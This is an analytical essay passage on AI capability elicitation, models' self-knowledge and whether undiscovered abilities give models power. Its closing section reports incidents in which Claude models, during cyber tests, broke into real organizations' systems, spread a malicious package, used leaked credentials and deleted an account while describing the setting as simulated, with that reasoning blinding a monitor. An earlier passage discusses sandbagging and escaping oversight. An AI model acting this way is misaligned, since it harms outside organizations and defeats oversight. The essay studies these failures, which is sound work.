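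A model that fails every attempt at a problem may still have some chance of solving it. For example, with a 1.2% chance of success on each attempt, it will fail all of 256 attempts about one time in twenty. A model that samples from its whole vocabulary gives every possible text some chance, however small. In the strictest sense, then, training never makes an impossible answer possible, but it can change whether an answer's chance is large enough to matter.

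Training can greatly raise a model's chance of solving a problem without teaching it any new step. Suppose a solution takes forty steps and the base model gets each step right 60% of the time. It will complete the whole solution about once in 750 million attempts. If training raises the figure for each step to 95%, the model will succeed about 13% of the time. The facts would support both one side's claim that the training only sharpened skills the model had and the other side's claim that the model can now solve a problem it would never have solved in practice.

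The second description is more useful for the question of power. Before training, neither the model nor anyone using it could have relied on getting the solution. A 5% chance is different, at least where something can check the answers, because twenty or thirty attempts are easy to make. The findings of Yue and colleagues are therefore important, even if "brings out what was there" describes them loosely, because someone with the base model, a checker and some patience already had much of what the training made convenient.

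### Four thousand questions

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in mathematics, written by a model it had not released. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. One of the proofs shows that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. These zeros govern how the prime numbers are spaced, and mathematicians had never proved a bound below 1.

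Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, as Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI estimates in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues put the cost of that computing very roughly at $100 to $1,000. The zeta function result was an exception and didn't come from the standard procedure.

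The model couldn't have memorized solutions to these problems, because nobody had published any, and it is very unlikely to have written long, correct proofs by chance. For 42% of the results, OpenAI included a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. However, Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction in two others that depended on it, and Leech and colleagues count 14 more proofs that needed repairs. These errors don't cast doubt on the hundreds of other manuscripts.

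The model's weights could already produce the solutions before anyone gave it these problems. No list of its abilities would have included proving a bound on the zeros of the zeta function, since nobody knew that such a proof existed. OpenAI discovered the ability by giving the model the problem, which cost little. For an earlier set of ten results, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens needed to find all the solutions at roughly $2,000.

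The wording of the request seems to matter too. In Scientific American, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland describes most of the prompt behind one successful OpenAI proof as "scaffolding aimed at getting the LLM to actually put in the effort". In Harding and Sharadin's terms, such a prompt affects how the model tries, which suggests that trying comes in degrees. A model may pass their test for being directed at a problem and still stop after a superficial attempt.

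The failures are harder to interpret than the successes. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and it made no publishable progress on more than 3,600 of them. Suppose it had a 1% chance of solving each of these in one attempt. Another attempt at each would produce about 36 more solutions, and 256 attempts at each would produce more than 3,300. Its chances surely vary widely, and for many of the problems they may be close to zero. But we can't tell from one failed attempt whether the model would solve a problem one time in a hundred or never.

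### Revealing or supplying

A friend who tells Cara that she still remembers the code brings out something she already has, while a friend who reads Ben the digits gives him information he lacks. That information can be measured in *bits*, where one bit is the amount that cuts the number of possibilities in half. A six-digit code is one of a million possibilities, so Ben's friend supplies about 20 bits of information about the code and Cara's friend supplies none.

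This suggests that elicitation reveals a capability if the help given to the model contains far less information about the answer than the answer itself does, and if the same help works on new problems. "Let's think step by step" meets both conditions, because the same five words are used for every problem, whereas asking the model to copy an answer from the prompt meets neither condition.

Someone who picks the best of k attempts also helps the model, by supplying up to log₂ k bits of information, which is 8 bits for 256 attempts and 10 for 1,024. The answer to an AIME question is one of a thousand numbers, or about 10 bits. With 1,024 attempts, the whole answer could therefore come from the person with the answer key, which is why a random guesser does so well. A proof that fills dozens of pages contains many thousands of bits, and a checker who picked it from a thousand attempts would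 have supplied at most about 10 of them. High scores at large k are good evidence of capability on long proofs and programs, but poor evidence on questions with short numerical answers unless someone also checks the reasoning.

The test misses help that teaches a general method. The formula for solving quadratic equations isn't specific to any one equation, but a student who couldn't solve them until she read it has learned something new. To account for this, we can ask whether the model would have come up with the method by itself. If a model recommends working step by step when someone asks how to approach a long sum, a prompt with the same advice gives it nothing new. If it has never encountered a rare language, a prompt that includes a grammar and a dictionary supplies much of its ability to translate. The model already had the ability to learn from the grammar, but that is a different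 capability from being able to translate the language.

When a task has several parts, testers can supply one part and see how the model does on the rest. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) does this for models that handle images as well as text. It compares a model's *natural capability*, its success rate without help, with its *intrinsic capability*, its success rate when the prompt includes correct answers to the earlier steps. Suppose a model can find the average height of the bars in a chart 30% of the time without help, and 95% of the time when the prompt lists the heights. The higher rate shows that the model can calculate averages, but not that it can read the heights from the chart, since the prompt supplied them. The paper also tests whether false answers to the earlier steps mislead the models.

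Another check is to give the same help to a model that probably lacks the capability. The step-by-step prompt raised the larger Gemma model's score by 64 percentage points and the smaller one's by less than 8. Both models got the same kind of prompt, so most of the difference must come from the models.

Steering is a less clear case than prompting. The signal that improved the larger model's mathematics contained no answers to the exam questions, and in that experiment it came from a different set of problems. By the first part of the test, then, steering reveals a capability the model already had. But the signal came from the effects of post-training on another model, so it may have carried over something general that the larger model would not have reached alone. Steering did little for the small Gemma model, which suggests that such signals depend heavily on what is already in the model,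 but that signal was for step-by-step reasoning, not mathematics.

When a capability appears after further training, it is harder still to tell whether the model already had it, because training changes the weights. Harding and Sharadin treat a retrained model as a new model. They add that if very little training produces a capability, this is indirect evidence that the original model had it. Reinforcement learning fits this approach fairly well. Marking an attempt right or wrong provides at most one bit of information, so a short training run can add little, while thousands of steps over a wide range of problems can add a great deal. This may partly explain why Liu and colleagues found new abilities after long training.

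The checked proofs in the mathematics release show that the solutions are correct, but not how much the prompts contributed to them. Someone would have to read the prompts to find out. The model deserves the credit for a solution only if the prompt didn't suggest the key idea, as when it just stated the problem and urged the model to keep working. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs.

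## Do AI models know what they can do, and does undiscovered ability give them power?

The easiest way to find out what a model can do would be to ask it. If models answered reliably, developers could skip much of the work of elicitation. We would also learn whether a model is more like Ann, who knows that she can open the safe, or like Cara, who wrongly thinks she can't. Researchers have tested how reliable the answers are by comparing what models predict about themselves with what they then do.

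### Predicting success before trying

This work began in 2022, when Kadavath and colleagues showed that language models can predict which questions they will answer correctly. Barkan, Black and Sourbut extended it from factual questions to programming in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025). They asked each model how likely it was to solve each of 1,140 short tasks in a single attempt, and separately had it attempt them.

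Such predictions can fail in two ways. A model is badly *calibrated* if its predicted success rate is higher or lower than its actual one. It *discriminates* badly if it predicts no higher chance of success on tasks it can do than on tasks it can't. A model that solves half the tasks and predicts a 50% chance of success on each one is perfectly calibrated but doesn't discriminate at all.

All the models were overconfident about what they could do, though most were better than chance at telling tasks they could do from tasks they couldn't. More capable models were not generally less overconfident or better at telling these tasks apart, except among Anthropic's Claude models.

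In a second experiment, the models could act on their predictions. Barkan and colleagues offered them nine programming contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. The researchers chose the tasks so that a model could solve half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. The models saw the results of their earlier contracts. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and made almost nothing. The models that improved did so mainly by turning down more work, and hardly got better at telling which tasks they could do.

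Longer tasks give a model more chances to notice that it is failing, but this helped less than Barkan and colleagues expected. They asked ten models to re-estimate their chance of success after every step of a software repair. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested *agents*, which are models that work in many steps with tools, on 100 harder repairs. One agent wrote each repair, and another agent built on the same model estimated whether the repair was correct.

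| Model | Actual success | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% |

Seeing the finished repair didn't clearly improve agents' estimates of whether it would work. In one case where the repair failed, an agent that had seen only the task gave it a 45% chance of success, because the repair depended on a detail the agent couldn't look up. An agent that saw the finished repair found it plausible and gave it an 82% chance.

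More recent tests have also found that models overestimate their abilities. In *Blind Spots* (2026), the best calibrated model, GLM-5.2, made predictions that were 13 to 15 percentage points too high, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B made predictions that were 38 to 41 points too high. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) tested models on puzzles that involve making a target number from a given set of numbers. The models almost never declined, even when they couldn't solve the puzzle and the prompt encouraged them to say so.

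### Abilities that models underrate

A model can be overconfident on average and still underrate itself on particular tasks. Kaddour and colleagues found that when a repair had failed, 62% of the estimates gave it at least a 70% chance of success. When a repair had worked, only 11% of the estimates gave it less than a 30% chance. At the three models' average success rate of 28%, that comes to about 45 confident overestimates and about 3 confident underestimates per 100 tasks. So these models do sometimes underrate themselves as Cara did, but rarely.

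Models underrate their speed. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) found that they overestimated how long their own tasks would take by a factor of four to seven, often predicting minutes for work that took seconds. They seem to have learned how long such tasks take people. An agent that relied on these estimates might turn down a job it had plenty of time to finish.

*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) asked models to write a question they would get wrong and supply the correct answer. Nearly all of them wrote factual questions whose answers they clearly knew. The paper concludes that the models are mistaken about their own limits. This is weak evidence of unrecognized ability, though, since a model may choose a bad example without any settled view of what it can do. A model could have written a better question by multiplying two large primes and asking for the factors, the kind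 of problem the owner's note set Ben.

### Is the answer about the model itself?

Models have done better on some other tests of self-knowledge. In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked models to list everything they knew about a topic, and found that large enough models had a sense of how much they knew about it.

Models can also describe tendencies that they acquired in training. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models to behave in a certain way and found that the models could describe this behavior without being trained to do so. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated this with one model trained to prefer risky gambles and another trained to write insecure code. When asked about these habits, the first model answered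 accurately 100% of the time and the second 85% of the time.

A very small change to the weights was enough to produce this self-knowledge, but the self-knowledge was specific to each habit. When Bozoukov and colleagues steered a model with the internal signal behind one habit and asked about the other, only 10% to 22% of the answers showed self-knowledge. These results also concern behavior that training had repeatedly reinforced. A latent capability is a harder case because the model may never have shown it.

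It is unclear whether a model has any special access to facts about itself. *Looking Inward* (2024) reported that models trained to predict their own behavior predicted it better than other models trained on the same data. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models without that training how they would behave, and then how "capable AI agents in general" would behave. When the models could see the exact test items, their answers about themselves correlated with their behavior at 0.24, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Their answers about AI agents in general correlated with it slightly more, at 0.28.

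One of the nine tests measured how well models do in different subjects. A model's scores had a correlation of 0.43 with its own predictions, 0.62 with other models' predictions about themselves, and 0.83 with other models' scores. So a tester can predict which subjects a model will find hard better from other models' scores than from its own predictions, because models mostly find the same subjects hard. Only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to a single model, so the test gives little evidence about whether a model would know of an ability that other models lack.

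Models also misjudge what would change their answers. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, added a misleading statement to an arithmetic problem that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve. Both models predicted that the statement would make no difference, but it led GPT-5.5 to the wrong answer in nine of ten attempts and Gemini in all ten. A model that can't predict the effect of one added sentence probably can't identify which prompt would bring out a hidden ability.

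Training can improve models' self-knowledge. Zeng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make three families of models better at predicting their own behavior, including on some kinds of questions that weren't in the training. They doubt that the models learned to introspect, since the gains could come from better general knowledge of how models behave. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded an agent for stating a level of confidence that matched its results. The agent learned to identify early which tasks it would fail, without doing worse at the tasks.

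### The argument for undiscovered power

Mistaken self-reports don't show that a model has any power it hasn't discovered. An argument for that claim needs three premises:

1. Under some input, the model would bring about the outcome.
2. The model has the access it needs, such as tools, accounts and time.
3. The model, or someone using it, is likely to find the input.

The first premise is about the model's competence. As before, success isn't evidence of competence when the prompt supplies the answer, and failure under a few prompts is very weak evidence against it.

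Access gives a model the opportunity to use its abilities. A model that can find flaws in software has no effect on any software while its weights sit unused on a disk. If an engineer connects the model to a company's servers, it gains an opportunity although its weights stay the same. Developers can therefore take away a model's power, or give it power by accident, without changing what it has learned.

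The chance of finding the input depends on how many people are looking and whether they would recognize it. Suppose one conversation in ten million contains a prompt that brings out a certain ability. Any one user is unlikely to come across it, but it will come up about ten times a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations. The user also has to notice that the result is good, which is easier with a working program than with medical advice.

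The premises also have to be true in the same setting. A model might show an ability only with a prompt that researchers use in a laboratory, and have the necessary tools only in a product where nobody uses that prompt. Each premise would then be true in one setting, but the model couldn't bring about the outcome in either.

### Who holds the power?

Even if all three premises are true, the power may not belong to the model. Suppose a historian, Hana, discovers a prompt that gets a model to translate medieval land registers accurately, which it otherwise does badly. She can have a register translated whenever she wants, so by Goldman's condition the power is hers. Other users have the causal ability to do the same, since they could type the same words. The developer could end Hana's power by withdrawing the model, but she has it until then, much as a general has power while his soldiers obey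 him.

The model supplies the skill, as Ender did for his commanders. To find out whether it has the power too, we can imagine it working as an agent on a land dispute that depends on one of these registers. If it would translate the register badly and lose the case, then it can't use the ability for a goal of its own, even though Hana can use it for hers. (Here a goal can simply be a task that someone has given the agent.)

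But an agent writes much of its own input, because it reads its own notes and reasoning. If Hana's prompt only says to list the abbreviations before translating, the agent might think of doing that by itself, and the ability would then serve its goals as well as Hana's. If the prompt contains a key to the abbreviations that only Hana has, the agent depends on her. If the ability appears only after further training, whoever can train the model, usually the developer, has the power to bring it out.

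### How much an undiscovered power matters

An agent can't plan around a power it doesn't know it has. In the contract experiment, Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions closely followed their own estimates of their chance of success. They accepted a contract only when that estimate was above some threshold. A model that gave itself a 20% chance on a task it could do would probably have declined the contract, and its ability would have made no difference. An agent's expectations about what it can achieve are more useful than its actual abilities for predicting what it will do next.

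Poor self-knowledge also makes some kinds of misbehavior harder. Suppose a model wanted to hide its ability by scoring exactly 50 out of 100 on a test. It could answer 50 questions it was sure about and get the rest wrong on purpose, but if only 35 of those 50 answers were right, it would score 35. Barkan and colleagues think current models would miss such targets by enough for testers to notice. They also expect overconfidence to hinder a model that tries to escape human oversight, because failed attempts would set it back. However, they warn that calibration could improve quickly.

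The case for precaution is that an undiscovered power can quickly become usable. Ben needs only a phone call to learn the code, and a model may need only a sentence in a prompt. Training takes longer, but one of Zeng and colleagues' experiments used fewer than 1,300 examples for each kind of question. A company that gives an agent access to its systems for six months should therefore consider what the agent could find out in that time, as well as what it would do today.

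Overconfidence makes an agent more likely to discover its abilities. Cara's ability stays hidden because she doesn't try, but an agent that almost never declines a task will soon discover abilities like hers. The powers it still misses will mostly be like Dan's, involving options it has never considered. Exploring its surroundings can reveal those too.

An agent can also use a power without representing it, if it is trying to do something else. We can then learn little from its plans about the harm it might cause, because they don't include that harm.

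### Real systems that a model called simulated

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during tests. The company later found a fourth incident. In all four, the prompt contained a fictional scenario, instructions to break into a target machine and retrieve a secret, and a statement that the model had no internet access. The model did have internet access because of a configuration mistake.

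The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. It reached the real internet by the 30th of its roughly 1,900 actions, and later uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's live database. Throughout, the model's written reasoning repeatedly described the environment as a simulation.

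In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had usually treated evidence of a real system as part of the simulation. Investigators took the outputs the model had received during the incident and showed them one at a time to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly described what it saw as real in only 1% of cases. It had even treated the security scanners that installed its package as scripted actors in the exercise.

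If we take the model's reasoning at face value, Mythos 5, like Ender, used a real power while describing the setting as an exercise. But Ender had little reason to doubt what his teachers told him, while Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that the setting was real and could interpret each piece correctly when it saw them separately. It was more like the man who let his dinner burn while he watched television, because it was in a position to know about its power even if it didn't.

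It is also unclear whether ignorance explains what the model did. Anthropic reran it from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, with stronger evidence that the system was real. The share of runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the test environment about as often as before. It abandoned its original route to the upload only when a message explicitly identified the target as a live machine on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of runs, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

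In July, Anthropic said that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, it withdrew that explanation and said it shouldn't have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed. It now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to reasoning biased towards continuing the task. An analysis of Mythos 5's internal signals weakly suggested that it had doubts it didn't express. So a model clearly used a power over real systems while denying that they were real, but it's less clear that it didn't know it had the power.

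The other models made different mistakes. An internal research model ran its own checks and wrongly concluded that it was in a replica of the whole internet. It broke into several outside systems before it recognized the name of a real company and stopped. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so its stopping may have been luck.

Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, partly because the company's name was nearly the same as the fictional target's. The model downloaded user records and deleted an account. Whenever the investigators asked who had authorized this, it conceded that nobody had. Opus 4.7 therefore knew it had power over a real system, but was mistaken about whether it had permission to use that power.

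People created the opportunity in these incidents without knowing it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts them with a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unauthorized actions in that test too. In the other four incidents, anyone who used the model's instructions to list what it could affect would have left out every real system it reached.

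The model's mistaken account of its situation could also mislead a monitor. When Anthropic later ran one of its automated monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. That safeguard wouldn't have depended on what the models knew about their power.
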